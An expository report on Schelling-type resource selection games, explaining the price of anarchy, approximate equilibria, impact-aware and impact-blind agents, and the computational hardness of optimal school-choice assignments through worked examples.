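# Price of anarchy and approximate equilibria in Schelling-type resource selection games

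## Selfish choice, the social optimum and the price of anarchy

Schelling-type resource selection games are mathematical models of people who choose among shared places, such as schools, pubs or neighbourhoods, and care about who else chooses the same one. They are named after the American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied around 1970 how individual preferences can sort a population into separate groups. Game theorists and computer scientists use the models to work out how far the result of selfish choices falls short of the best arrangement a planner could impose.

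School choice is a natural example. *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents* (Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a city in which families of different ethnic groups choose among nearby schools, and each family wants a certain share of its children's schoolmates to be from its own group. Earlier research cited there found that schools are more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, so families seem to act on such preferences.

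Suppose a small city has five red families, three blue families and two schools, North and South, which all eight families can reach. (Red and blue stand for any two groups. The numbers in this and the other small examples without a named source were calculated for this report.) The families are the *agents* of the game. A family's *strategy* is the school it picks, and an *assignment* lists the choices of all the families. An agent's *utility* measures how well it does. Here, a family's utility is the share of families at its school that are of its own type, including itself, capped at one half, so a family does worse when its type is outnumbered but gains nothing from being in a majority.

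Suppose three red families and one blue family start at North, and two of each at South. Seven of the eight have what they want, a school where at least half the families share their color. The blue family at North is the exception, since its color makes up only a quarter of the school. It switches to South, where three of the five families are then blue. This switch is an *improving move*, meaning that it raises the utility of the agent who makes it while everyone else stays put. The two red families at South now make up only two fifths of the school, so one of them leaves for North. The other, now alone among three blue families, follows. North ends up with the five red families and South with the three blue ones, and no family can do better by moving alone. Such an assignment is a *pure Nash equilibrium* ("pure" because each agent settles on one option instead of choosing at random).

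No family in this city wanted separation, and another assignment would also have pleased everyone. With two red families at North, and three red and three blue at South, all eight would have had the same utility. That assignment is also a Nash equilibrium, but the families did not reach it.

### Schelling's two models

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, found cascades like this one by hand. He scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the remaining third empty. Each counter stood for a resident who wanted at least half of her neighbours, the occupants of the eight surrounding squares, to share her colour. At the start 43 residents were discontent. Schelling moved them one by one to the nearest empty square that met their demand, then moved those whom the first moves had made discontent, until nobody wanted to move.

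On the random starting board, about half of the average resident's neighbours shared her colour. In one run, this share had risen to four fifths for one colour and five sixths for the other by the time residents stopped moving, and the number of residents with no neighbour of the opposite colour had risen from 13 to 54. In another run, with the same starting board but a different order of moves, two thirds of the residents ended up with no neighbour of the opposite colour.

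When two groups were equal in size and residents wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them, Schelling found only slight segregation, with like neighbours outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When residents demanded a half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1, and most of the rise came between demands of 35 and 50 per cent. When one group was half as numerous as the other, a demand for about a third was enough to take the minority from one like neighbour for every two unlike to two for every one. In *Schelling Games on Graphs*, Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues summarise the finding as strong segregation even among people who would accept being in the minority. For equal groups, that summary is fair when demands are close to one half but too strong when they are about one third. Schelling thought his samples were too small for serious generalisation.

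His other model replaces the board with a single neighbourhood that has a fixed boundary and in which everyone sees the same mixture. People differ in how many of the other group they will accept relative to their own. In Schelling's example, 100 white and 50 Black people would all like to live there. The most tolerant white person accepts two Black residents for each white one, the least tolerant accepts none, and tolerance falls in a straight line between them. If the W most tolerant whites have moved in, the least tolerant of them accepts a ratio of 2(1 − W/100), so all of them accept up to 2W(1 − W/100) Black neighbours. This limit is 50 when W = 50 and 37.5 when W = 75. Tolerance among the Black people follows the same line.

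Many mixtures, such as 25 of each group, would then suit everyone inside, but none lasts because they also attract outsiders. One group comes to predominate, the least tolerant members of the other group leave, and each departure makes the ratio worse for those who stay. Only an all-white and an all-Black neighbourhood are stable. If each group has 100 people and its most tolerant member accepts a ratio of five to one, a mixture of 80 and 80 is also stable, but a neighbourhood that starts out all one colour will reach it only if more than a quarter of the other group enters together.

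Schelling remarked that this model fits membership of a church, club or restaurant at least as well as it fits residence. It is a closer ancestor of resource selection games than his board model, because all users of a resource, such as a school, face the same mixture and any number can join. The board model, in which each square holds one person and neighbourhoods overlap, led to a separate family, Schelling games on graphs.

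Neither model fully explains segregation in actual cities. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and conceded that, on grounds of civil rights and equity, both might matter more than his own subject. He also warned that one can rarely infer people's motives from the pattern they produce. The miniature city is an example, since the segregated assignment and the mixed one come from identical preferences.

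### Putting a number on the loss

To judge an assignment as a whole, game theorists usually add up the utilities of all agents and call the total *social welfare*. An assignment with the highest possible total is a *social optimum*. In the miniature city both equilibria have a welfare of 4, eight families with one half each, and no assignment does better, so selfish choice costs nothing there by this measure. (The segregated school system and the mixed one also come out equal, which some readers will count against the measure.)

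Often there is a loss. Let two people, Ana and Ben, each choose option X or option Y, with these utilities, Ana's first:

| | Ben chooses X | Ben chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses X** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana chooses Y** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |

The social optimum is the cell where each player gets 6, for a welfare of 12. It is not an equilibrium, because Ana can get 7 by switching to X, and Ben can get 7 by switching to Y. If Ana switches, both are at X, where Ana gets 7 and Ben gets 3. This is an equilibrium with a welfare of 10, because Ben would get 0 by leaving and Ana would drop to 6. Both at Y is also an equilibrium, with a welfare of 8.

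The *price of anarchy* is the optimum's welfare divided by that of the worst equilibrium, here 12/8 = 1.5. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead, here 12/10 = 1.2. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium loses no welfare relative to the optimum.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the first of these ratios for networks whose users send traffic without a central authority. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but they used the worst equilibrium to measure what a system loses when nobody coordinates it. In their simplest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If both choose at random, they pick the same link half the time, and the expected load on the busier link is 1.5, compared with 1 when they use different links. They first called the ratio the "coordination ratio",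 but "price of anarchy" had replaced that term by the time of the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

Unlike the price of anarchy, the price of stability concerns a designer who can propose a solution to everyone but cannot stop anyone from defecting, as Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues describe in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. The best solution she can propose is therefore the best equilibrium.

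For a class of games, each price is the largest value that the ratio takes in any game of the class, and the two can differ greatly. Anshelevich and colleagues study users who split the cost of the network links they share. Because these are costs rather than utilities, the equilibrium's total is the numerator of the ratio. Suppose k users need to connect the same two points, over either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. If everyone is on the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. Nobody gains by moving, so the group pays k times the minimum, and the price of anarchy grows with the number of users.

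The price of stability in these games is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k for k users, which is about 5.2 for a hundred users. An example with three users comes arbitrarily close to this bound. They can share a route that costs slightly more than 1 in total, or use private routes that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Sharing is optimal, but each user's share is slightly more than 1/3, so the user with the cheapest private route leaves. The other two would then each pay slightly more than 1/2, so the user whose private route costs 1/2 leaves too. The last user would pay slightly more than 1 alone, and also switches to a private route. The only equilibrium therefore costs 11/6, or about 1.83.

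The price of anarchy is a worst case over instances, not an average. A price of anarchy of 2 means that some instance, perhaps a contrived one, has an equilibrium with half the optimal welfare, or that instances come arbitrarily close to this. A typical city may lose less than half. The measure covers only games that have an equilibrium, a condition that Agarwal and colleagues include in their definition.

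### Settling for nearly stable

Some games have no equilibrium. Milchtaich and Zalkind, in *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, give an example with two identical resources and two players, one who prefers to share a resource and one who prefers to be alone. Whenever they share a resource, the second player leaves, and whenever they are apart, the first follows. Adding a third player of either kind restores an equilibrium.

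Researchers therefore also study a weaker notion, the *β-approximate equilibrium*, in which no agent can multiply her utility by more than β by moving alone. An ordinary equilibrium is the case β = 1. Suppose the sociable player values company 1.2 times as much as solitude, and the loner values solitude 1.2 times as much as company. Then every assignment in their game is a 1.2-approximate equilibrium. In Ana and Ben's table, the social optimum is a 7/6-approximate equilibrium, because the most either can do by moving alone is raise their utility from 6 to 7. The optimum is therefore stable if neither would move for a gain of about 17 per cent.

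Approximate equilibria are also useful because exact ones can take a long time to reach. Even when an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, the number of moves that agents need to reach it by improving one at a time can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as Anshelevich and colleagues show for their cost-sharing games.

### Why moves come to an end when only numbers matter

In some games, improving moves provably always stop. The classic example is the *congestion game*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In these games, the payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it, not on who they are. Rosenthal let agents use several resources at once, but the case where each agent uses one is enough to illustrate the idea.

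Say that a family at North gets 10 if it is alone there, 6 if there are two families and 2 if there are three, and that the figures for South are 7, 4 and 1. Three families all start at North, with 2 each. Now go through the schools and add up the payoffs for a first user, a second user and so on, up to the number actually present: 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. One family moves to South and gets 7 instead of 2. The sum becomes 10 + 6 + 7 = 23. It has gone up by 5, exactly the family's own gain, because a move strikes out the last term at the school the family leaves and adds the next term at the school it joins. In symbols, if n_r agents use resource r and f_r(m) is the payoff there with m users, the sum is

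$$\Phi = \sum_r \sum_{m=1}^{n_r} f_r(m).$$

Φ is a *potential function*, a single number for each assignment that changes in the same direction with every improving move. It tracks the mover's gain but not her move's effect on everyone else, so it differs from social welfare, which goes from 6 to 19 in the example.

Every improving move raises Φ, so no assignment can recur. Since there are only finitely many assignments, every sequence of improving moves must end, a guarantee known as the *finite improvement property*. The sequence can end only where no improving move remains, which is a Nash equilibrium. Milchtaich (1996) notes the converse in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*. If improving moves always end, then some function rises with every improving move. One such function counts, for each assignment, the assignments from which improving moves can lead to it.

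A potential can also bound the price of stability, which is how Anshelevich and colleagues get their limit. In their games the potential falls with each improving move, and it is never less than the total cost or more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times that cost. If the users start at the optimum and make improving moves until none are left, the potential never rises, so the equilibrium they reach costs at most that multiple of the optimum.

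### When it matters who the others are

These guarantees assume that payoffs depend only on how many agents use each resource, and they weaken when agents differ. Milchtaich kept the dependence on numbers but gave each player her own payoff function for each resource, which never increases as more players choose that resource. A pure equilibrium still always exists, but improving moves can cycle even with two players and three resources, so the finite improvement property fails. If players also differ in how strongly their presence affects others, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

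When agents care about type, the same newcomer pleases some users of a school and displeases others, and Rosenthal's sum can depend on the order in which agents arrive. Suppose two red families and one blue family share a school, and each family's utility is the share of its own type there. If they arrive in the order red, red, blue, their shares on arrival are 1, 1 and 1/3, which add up to 14/6. In the order blue, red, red, the shares are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 13/6. The sum therefore isn't determined by the assignment alone and cannot serve as its potential, though some other function may still rise with each improving move.

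## Describing the situation as a Schelling resource selection game

Rosenthal's sum doesn't work when agents care who else is present, so games with types need their own description. Gadea Harder and colleagues introduced one, the *Schelling Resource Selection Game*. It describes a school system or a set of pubs by the places, the people and their types, which places each person can reach, and one number for how much company of their own type people want.

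### The parts of the game

The places are the *resources*. An *accessibility graph* is a network with a dot for every agent and every resource, and a line between each agent and each resource she can use. Each agent picks exactly one of the resources she can use, and any number of agents can pick the same one.

Every agent is red or blue, and there is at least one of each. Let R be the number of red agents who use a resource and B the number of blue agents. The own-type share is R/(R + B) for its red users and B/(R + B) for its blue users. An agent counts herself, so one who uses a resource alone has a share of 1. Her utility is the smaller of her own-type share and the *threshold* τ, a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for everyone:

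$$u_{\text{red}} = \min\left\{\frac{R}{R+B},\ \tau\right\}, \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \min\left\{\frac{B}{R+B},\ \tau\right\}.$$

The miniature city of the previous section is a game of this kind with τ = 1/2. If τ = 1, the cap has no effect and an agent gains whenever her share increases. If three red agents and one blue agent use a resource and τ = 3/5, each red agent gets utility 3/5 although her share is 3/4, and the blue agent gets 1/4.

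Gadea Harder and colleagues cap utility at τ to simplify their proofs. Their results also hold if an agent who has reached the threshold gets a utility of 1. That version divides every utility by τ, so the ratio between two assignments' welfare stays the same.

### Moves that count one's own arrival, and moves that do not

Suppose a red agent considers moving to a resource with t users, a share s of whom are red. If she counts her own arrival, she expects a red share of (st + 1)/(t + 1) there. If this share, capped at τ, exceeds her current utility, the move is an *impact-aware* improving move, which is the usual improving move in game theory. If she ignores her own arrival, the move is an *impact-blind* improving move when s, also capped at τ, exceeds her current utility.

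An assignment is an *impact-aware equilibrium* if no agent has an impact-aware improving move, and an *impact-blind equilibrium* if no agent has an impact-blind one. Impact-blind equilibria always exist. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* that impact-aware equilibria also always exist, for every τ and for more than two types.

The two ways of judging a move differ by

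$$\frac{st+1}{t+1} - s = \frac{1-s}{t+1},$$

which is never negative, because a newcomer cannot lower the share of her own type. A move that looks better to an agent who ignores her arrival is therefore also better when she counts it. If an assignment offers no impact-aware improving move, it offers no impact-blind one either, so every impact-aware equilibrium is also an impact-blind equilibrium. An empty resource has no share to compare. Gadea Harder and colleagues stipulate that an impact-blind agent whose utility is below τ counts a move there as an improvement, and she is right to, because she will have a share of 1.

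The converse fails. Let each of two resources have one red and one blue user, let all four agents have access to both, and set τ = 1. Everyone has a utility of 1/2 and sees a share of 1/2 at the other resource, so impact-blind agents stay where they are. But a red agent who moved would be one of two red agents among three users, with a share of 2/3. The assignment is therefore an impact-blind equilibrium and not an impact-aware one. Its welfare is 2, while separating the colours would give everyone a utility of 1 and a welfare of 4. (For τ of 1/2 or less, all four agents already have the most they can get, and the assignment is stable in both senses.)

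Impact-blind agents in this game can thus err only by staying when they would gain by leaving. This depends on their always welcoming more of their own type. *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games* (Zeiler, 2025) studies agents who like one particular mixture best and shows that they can also err by moving. Suppose a red agent wants exactly half of the users to be red, but only 2/5 of the users at her current resource are. A resource with one red and one blue user looks perfect to her, but once she joins it, 2/3 of its users are red, which is further from half than 2/5.

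### A game with six agents

The gap between the two equilibria also shows up in a smaller decision, with only one agent free to choose. Gadea Harder and colleagues describe the game, and the welfare figures are calculations made here. Resource 1 has one red user who can go nowhere else. Resource 2 has three red users and one blue user who are also fixed. One more blue agent can use either resource, and τ = 1. The game therefore has just two assignments:

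| Utility of | Free agent on resource 1 | Free agent on resource 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the free blue agent | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| the red agent on resource 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| each of the three red agents on resource 2 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| the fixed blue agent on resource 2 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| **Social welfare** | **3.5** | **3.6** |

The social optimum puts the free agent on resource 2. If she counts her own arrival, she moves to resource 1, where her utility is 1/2 instead of 2/5. She gains 0.1, but the red agent she joins loses 0.5 and the blue agent she leaves behind loses 0.15. The three red agents she leaves gain 0.45 in total, so welfare falls by 0.1. Once on resource 1 she stays, so the only impact-aware equilibrium has her there. Welfare at the optimum is 3.6/3.5, or about 1.03, times the welfare at this equilibrium.

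An impact-blind agent on resource 2 sees no blue users on resource 1, so she has no reason to move, and the optimum is an impact-blind equilibrium. The other assignment is also one, because an agent on resource 1 with a share of 1/2 sees only one blue user in four on resource 2. An impact-blind free agent therefore stays at the optimum if she starts there, but does not move to it from the other assignment. If she counts her own arrival, moving away from the optimum multiplies her utility by at most 1.25, so the optimum is a 1.25-approximate equilibrium.

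### When agents can reasonably ignore their own effect

The choice of agent type depends partly on what people can find out. Gadea Harder and colleagues give the example of a large technical system whose operators report that 25 per cent of users are red and 75 per cent blue, without saying how many there are. If the system has 4 users, a red newcomer raises the red share to 40 per cent, but if it has 400, the share rises only to 25.2 per cent. A red agent whose present share is 30 per cent would gain by joining a system with 12 users or fewer and lose by joining a larger one.

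Gadea Harder and colleagues argue that ignoring one's impact is a sensible response to this uncertainty. A risk-averse agent assumes the worst case, in which the resource has so many users that her arrival makes no difference, so she goes by the reported share. A risk-neutral agent averages over the possible numbers of users, and if she expects many, the average is also close to the reported share. Gadea Harder and colleagues also remark, without a theorem, that as the number of agents grows, the Bayesian equilibria of the game with incomplete information (those in which every agent does best given her beliefs about what she cannot observe) converge to the impact-blind equilibria.

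The argument is weakest where two resources look equally good. In the four-agent example, a red agent knows that her arrival would raise the red share at the other resource above one half, however many agents use it. She knows that she would gain by moving, but not how much. She stays only if she ignores gains that might be negligible or finds moving slightly inconvenient.

Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026) make the same simplification in *Cities at Play*, where residents choose neighbourhoods by how many people live there. They treat each resident as infinitely small because real populations are usually large, and they note that their results also hold for finitely many residents. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) formally justifies the simplification for congestion games. As the number of players grows and the weight of each shrinks to zero, the Nash equilibria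 approach *Wardrop equilibria*, in which no player's own choice affects the congestion they face.

When utility depends on shares, impact-blindness is a reasonable assumption only if the resource an agent considers has many users. A large total population is not enough. Suppose resource 2 in the six-agent example had 3,000 fixed red users and 1,000 fixed blue ones, while resource 1 still had one red user. The free blue agent would have a share of about 1/4 on resource 2 and 1/2 on resource 1, so she could about double her utility by moving. An impact-blind agent would overlook this, even in a population of 4,002, because resource 1 has no blue users before she joins. Impact-blindness therefore suits a choice between large schools better than a choice between a large school and a tiny one.

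### Choosing the threshold

With τ = 1, people always prefer more of their own type, while with τ = 1/2 they mind only being in the minority. The red and blue shares of a resource add up to 1, so both types can reach the threshold on the same resource only if τ is at most 1/2.

The threshold affects both which assignments are good and how agents behave. In another example from Gadea Harder and colleagues, there are four red and four blue agents, two resources, and τ = 3/5. The social optimum has two blue agents and one red agent on resource 1, and three red and two blue agents on resource 2, for a welfare of 62/15, or about 4.13. One of the blue agents on resource 2 can also use resource 1, and she moves there because it raises her utility from 2/5 to 3/5. She would move even if she ignored her own arrival, because blue agents already make up two thirds of resource 1. After her move, each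 resource has three agents of one colour and one of the other, and welfare falls to 4.1.

The move makes the red agents on resource 2 a larger majority, but they had already reached the threshold, so their utility does not increase. With τ = 1 it would increase, and the same move would raise welfare from about 4.27 to 5. In the six-agent example, if τ is 2/5 or less, the free agent already has maximum utility on resource 2, so she has no reason to move and the optimum becomes an impact-aware equilibrium.

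Schelling's neighbourhood model also uses thresholds, but its residents differ in tolerance, while here the same τ applies to everyone. This makes the game easier to analyse but excludes the chain of departures that differences in tolerance set off in his model. A threshold also rules out people who would dislike a school made up entirely of their own group. Zeiler cites social survey research that casts doubt on the assumption that people want as many of their own type as possible.

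### Who can reach which resource

Zeiler's everyday reason for restricting access is that some schools are too far away. Caetano and Macartney (2019), in *What Determines School Segregation?*, offer evidence that location matters. They compared adjacent census blocks served by different schools to estimate how much of the difference in pupils between the schools was explained by the difference between the blocks. Neighbourhood factors accounted for 66 per cent of racial segregation across schools and 42 per cent of economic segregation. This supports tying families to nearby schools in the game, although "neighbourhood factors" covers more than distance. The game also takes homes as given, while some families choose a home for its school.

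The accessibility graph represents distance crudely, since a school is either open to a family or closed to it. It doesn't distinguish between a school next door and one half an hour away if both are open. But the access restrictions make the game interesting. If everyone could use every resource and there were at least two, a planner could give everyone τ by sending all red agents to one and all blue agents to another. Finding the best assignment under restricted access is computationally hard in general.

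Selfish agents would also do well without access restrictions, at least when τ = 1 and agents count their own arrival. If an equilibrium had both types on some resource A, every other resource would have to be mixed too, because otherwise some agent on A could get a utility of 1 by moving to a resource that was empty or used only by its own type. Let B be one of these other resources. The red agents on A would stay only if their share were higher than the red share on B, since a red newcomer would raise the share there. By the same reasoning, the red agents on B would stay only if their share were higher than the red share on A, which is a contradiction. Every impact-aware equilibrium therefore separates the types completely and gives everyone a utility of 1, so the price of anarchy is 1. Any loss of welfare among such agents comes from the limits on access. Agents who ignore their own arrival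 can lose welfare even with free access, as the four-agent example showed.

### Resources of equal quality

Gadea Harder and colleagues assume that all resources are identical in quality, so an agent judges a resource only by who else uses it. They also assume that any number of agents can use a resource and that crowding does no harm. These assumptions isolate the effect of type, which is useful for theory, but real schools differ in their teachers and buildings and have limited places.

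Differences in quality between resources could help or hurt welfare. If everyone on resource 2 in the six-agent example received an extra 0.1 for its better facilities, the free agent would gain nothing by leaving, and the optimum would be an impact-aware equilibrium. Gairing and colleagues study neighbourhoods that differ in attractiveness, and give an example in which a very slight advantage draws the whole population into one neighbourhood and destroys nearly all welfare. Residents in their model care about crowding, not type, so the example does not carry over directly, but it suggests that even small differences in quality could do harm.

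### The relation to hedonic diversity games

The models most similar to this game let agents form groups freely, with no resources to choose among. In a *hedonic game*, agents divide themselves into groups, called coalitions, and each cares only about the coalition she is in. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) introduced a version with two types of agents, in which each agent ranks coalitions by the fraction of each type. Its example is a conference dinner where some junior researchers want to relax among themselves while others want to meet senior colleagues. Agents can have different rankings, and any agent can join any coalition or leave to be alone.

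Because hedonic diversity games let agents have different preferences, some of these games have no outcome that is stable against moves by single agents. In Milchtaich and Zalkind's two-player game, for example, a blue agent who wants company can forever follow a red agent who wants to be alone. Boehmer and Elkind (2019), in *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games*, prove that deciding whether a given game has such an outcome is NP-complete, so no fast method is known that works for every game.

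The Schelling Resource Selection Game allows far fewer kinds of preferences, since every agent wants a larger share of her own type up to the same threshold, but it allows any pattern of access to resources. Gadea Harder and colleagues point out that it therefore generalises the hedonic diversity games in which agents have such preferences. Each resource corresponds to a possible coalition, and the hedonic game is the case in which every agent can reach every resource. The match is exact only if there are also at least as many resources as agents, so that anyone who wants to be alone can be. If a red and a blue agent have only one resource, they must share it, while in the hedonic game they would separate.

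Without limits on access or on the number of resources, agents who favour their own type can each use a resource alone. In an example by Bredereck and colleagues, smokers want to be with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, and the outcome in which everybody sits alone is stable because each agent has a share of 1, the highest possible. A family choosing among three nearby schools cannot choose to be alone.

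Other researchers have added restrictions to a hedonic game in which agents have the opposite preferences. In the Bakers and Millers game, each baker wants to be where there are many millers and few other bakers, and each miller wants the reverse. *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025) studies the case in which each baker can use only certain locations, while millers can go anywhere.

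## Finding the best possible assignment

Computing the price of anarchy or the price of stability requires the optimal welfare, or at least an upper bound on it.

### An upper bound that needs no search

No agent's utility can exceed τ, so n agents together get at most τn. The optimum reaches this bound exactly when some assignment gives every agent utility τ. In the miniature city, where eight families have a threshold of 1/2, the bound is 4. Both equilibria reach it, so both are optimal.

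The bound is loose where limits on access force agents of different types to share resources. In the six-agent example, the bound is 6, while the optimum is 3.6. In the eight-agent example of Gadea Harder and colleagues, with τ = 3/5, the bound is 4.8, while the optimum is about 4.13.

For τ = 1, a short calculation made here gives a tighter bound. A resource with R red and B blue users contributes (R² + B²)/(R + B) to welfare, which equals (R + B) − 2RB/(R + B). Summing over all resources in use gives

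$$W = n - \sum_r \frac{2R_rB_r}{R_r+B_r}.$$

The loss at a resource never shrinks when another user joins, so it is at least the loss caused by the agents who can use only that resource. In the six-agent example, three red agents and one blue agent can use only resource 2, so the loss there is at least 2 · 3 · 1/4 = 1.5 wherever the free agent goes. The optimum is therefore at most 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The smallest possible loss at a resource used by both types is 1, which occurs when it has one user of each type. So if every assignment mixes the types at some resource, the optimum is at most n − 1.

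### Why the optimum is hard to find

Gadea Harder and colleagues proved that for every τ above 0 it is NP-hard to decide whether all agents can reach the threshold. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast method. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

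The proof by Gadea Harder and colleagues starts from (3,4)-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-hard. Its input is a formula made up of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or", with no variable in more than four clauses. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. They turn any such formula into a game in which everyone can reach the threshold exactly when the answer is yes, so a fast method for deciding whether everyone can reach the threshold would also solve (3,4)-SAT quickly.

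Take this formula with three clauses, and let τ = 1/2:

- X or Y or Z
- not-X or not-Y or Z
- not-X or Y or not-Z

Each variable becomes two resources, so the game has resources X, not-X, Y, not-Y, Z and not-Z. Each variable also gets a block of 2⌈4/τ⌉ red agents who can use only its two resources. The brackets mean rounding up, so each block has 16 agents here. Each clause becomes one blue agent who can use the three resources in that clause. The game has 48 red agents and 3 blue ones.

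If some truth values make every clause true, each red block can go to the resource for its variable's false literal. When X is true, for example, its block goes to not-X and leaves X empty. Every blue agent's clause contains a true literal, so she can go to that literal's resource, which has no red agents. No resource is mixed, and everyone reaches the threshold. If X, Y and Z are all true, for example, the second blue agent goes to Z and the third to Y.

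Suppose instead that some assignment gives every agent at least the threshold share. Call a variable false if at least half of its red block is on the resource named after it, and true otherwise. A false variable's resource then has at least 8 red users. No variable appears in more than four clauses, so at most four blue agents can use any one resource, and the blue share on a false variable's resource is at most 4/(4 + 8) = 1/3. Every blue agent has a share of at least 1/2, so each must be on a true variable's resource, which makes her clause true. For any other τ, the blue share on a false variable's resource is at most 4/(4 + 4/τ) = τ/(1 + τ), which is below τ.

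Setting X and Y to true and Z to false makes the second clause false. The red blocks are then on not-X, not-Y and Z, the only three resources the second blue agent can use, so her share there is 1/17. Splitting the blocks evenly would raise it only to 1/9 if she were the only blue user. This formula is easy to satisfy because each clause rules out only one of the eight ways to set three variables, but 100 variables can be set in about 10³⁰ ways.

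Computing the optimum is NP-hard too, because comparing its welfare with τn would decide whether everyone can reach the threshold. Finding the best equilibrium is also NP-hard. If everyone has reached the threshold, nobody wants to move, so the best equilibrium has welfare τn whenever any assignment does. However, Alimi and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium takes only polynomial time for every τ. In a hard instance, one can therefore find an equilibrium and still not know how much better the optimum is.

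Agarwal and colleagues proved that maximising welfare is also NP-hard in Schelling games on graphs, and *Modified Schelling Games* (2020) extends this result to a variant of those games. *Welfare optimization for resource allocation with peer effects* (Qiu, Rosenkrantz and colleagues, 2025) gives efficient methods that come arbitrarily close to the optimum when the number of groups is fixed and the network meets certain spatial conditions.

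### When each agent has at most two resources

The reduction gives each blue agent three resources. If no agent has more than two and τ = 1, Gadea Harder and colleagues show that one can quickly decide whether everyone can get a utility of 1. For this to happen, no resource can hold both types, so each must be assigned one colour. For a red agent who can use A or B, A or B must be red, and for a blue agent, A or B must be blue. These clauses have two parts instead of three, so the problem is 2-SAT, which can be solved quickly.

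1. Give every resource that is some agent's only option the colour of that agent.
2. Follow the consequences. Whenever one of an agent's two resources has the wrong colour for her, the other must take her colour. If a resource would need both colours, the answer is no.
3. If some resources still have no colour, try red for one of them and follow the consequences. If they contradict each other, undo them and try blue. If both colours fail, the answer is no. If one works, keep it and continue with the next resource.
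4. Once every resource has a colour, send each agent to a resource of her own colour.

Suppose there are three resources, A, B and C. One red and one blue agent can each use A or B, another red and another blue agent can each use B or C, and a third blue agent can use A or C. Welfare reaches its upper bound of 5 only if each resource is used by agents of a single color. If A is red, the blue agent with A and B needs B to be blue, so the red agent with B and C needs C to be red. That leaves the blue agent with A and C without a blue resource, so A must be blue. The red agent with A and B then needs B to be red, and the blue agent with B and C needs C to be blue. Welfare is therefore 5 when both red agents use B and the blue agents use A and C.

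If we add a third red agent who can use A or C, both colours for A fail, and the procedure returns only the answer no, without an optimal assignment. Here we can find one using the bound of n − 1, which is 5 for six agents. We reach 5 by putting the new red agent on C and leaving the others as they were, with two blue agents on A and one on C. In larger games the optimum may be well below n − 1, and the procedure does not help to find it.

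Gadea Harder and colleagues state the result for τ = 1, but the argument works for any τ above 1/2, because a mixed resource then cannot satisfy both types. It fails for lower thresholds.

### When each resource is open to only two agents

Gadea Harder and colleagues also found a fast way to compute the optimum itself for every τ when each resource is open to just two agents.

1. Look for a resource that only one agent, or only agents of one colour, can still use. Assign those agents to it, remove them and the resource, and repeat until no such resource is left.
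2. Each remaining resource is open to one red and one blue agent. Find a *maximum matching*, which gives as many agents as possible a resource of their own. Standard algorithms do this quickly.
3. Send every agent who is left over to any resource open to her.

The agents placed in step 1 have full utility, and nobody who remains could have used their resources. Among the rest, agents lose utility only where a red and a blue agent share. If n agents use k resources and no resource has more than two users, then n − k resources have two. The best assignment is therefore the one that uses the most resources, which is what a maximum matching provides. (If τ is at most 1/2, no search is needed, because two users of different colours each have a share of 1/2 and are already satisfied.)

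Suppose there are four resources and six agents, with τ = 1. Resource A is open to red agents 1 and 2, B to red agent 2 and blue agent 1, C to red agent 3 and blue agent 2, and D to blue agent 2 and red agent 4. Step 1 puts red agents 1 and 2 on A. Blue agent 1 is then the only remaining agent who can use B, so she goes there. Three agents remain for C and D, so two of them must share. A maximum matching gives C to red agent 3 and D to red agent 4, and blue agent 2 joins either of them. Four agents get utility 1 and two get 1/2, so the welfare is 5, while the upper bound is 6.

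This case hardly fits schools, but it could describe two-person offices. The 2-SAT case is more realistic, since many families may have only two schools within reach.

### Where the fast methods stop

When τ is above 1/2 and every agent can use exactly three resources, deciding whether all agents can be satisfied is equivalent to deciding whether a formula with no clause mixing plain and negated variables is satisfiable. Each resource corresponds to a variable, each red agent to a clause of plain variables, and each blue agent to a clause of negated variables. Darmann and Döcker (2016) proved in *Monotone 3-Sat-4 is NP-complete* that the formula problem remains NP-hard even if no variable appears in more than four clauses. The assignment problem is therefore NP-hard even if no resource is open to more than four agents.

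If that limit is three instead of four, the answer is always yes. Any group of g agents has 3g links to resources, and each resource accounts for at most three of them, so the group can reach at least g resources. By Hall's theorem on matchings, every agent can then have a resource of her own. Craig Tovey proved the corresponding fact about formulas in 1984. *Computational complexity of some restricted instances of 3-SAT*, by Berman, Karpinski and Scott, gives a polynomial-time method for formulas in which a fixed number of variables appear four times and all others three times. So a few resources with four links do not by themselves make the problem hard.

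### What to do in a hard instance

Actual school systems rarely fit any of these cases, but one can still estimate the ratio between the optimum and an equilibrium, most easily by replacing the optimum with τn. This can overstate the loss from selfish choice but never understate it. A ratio close to 1 therefore shows that the equilibrium is nearly optimal, while a high ratio may only reflect limits on access that also constrain the planner. This makes τn suitable for proving that the loss never exceeds a certain factor, and Gadea Harder and colleagues use it that way.

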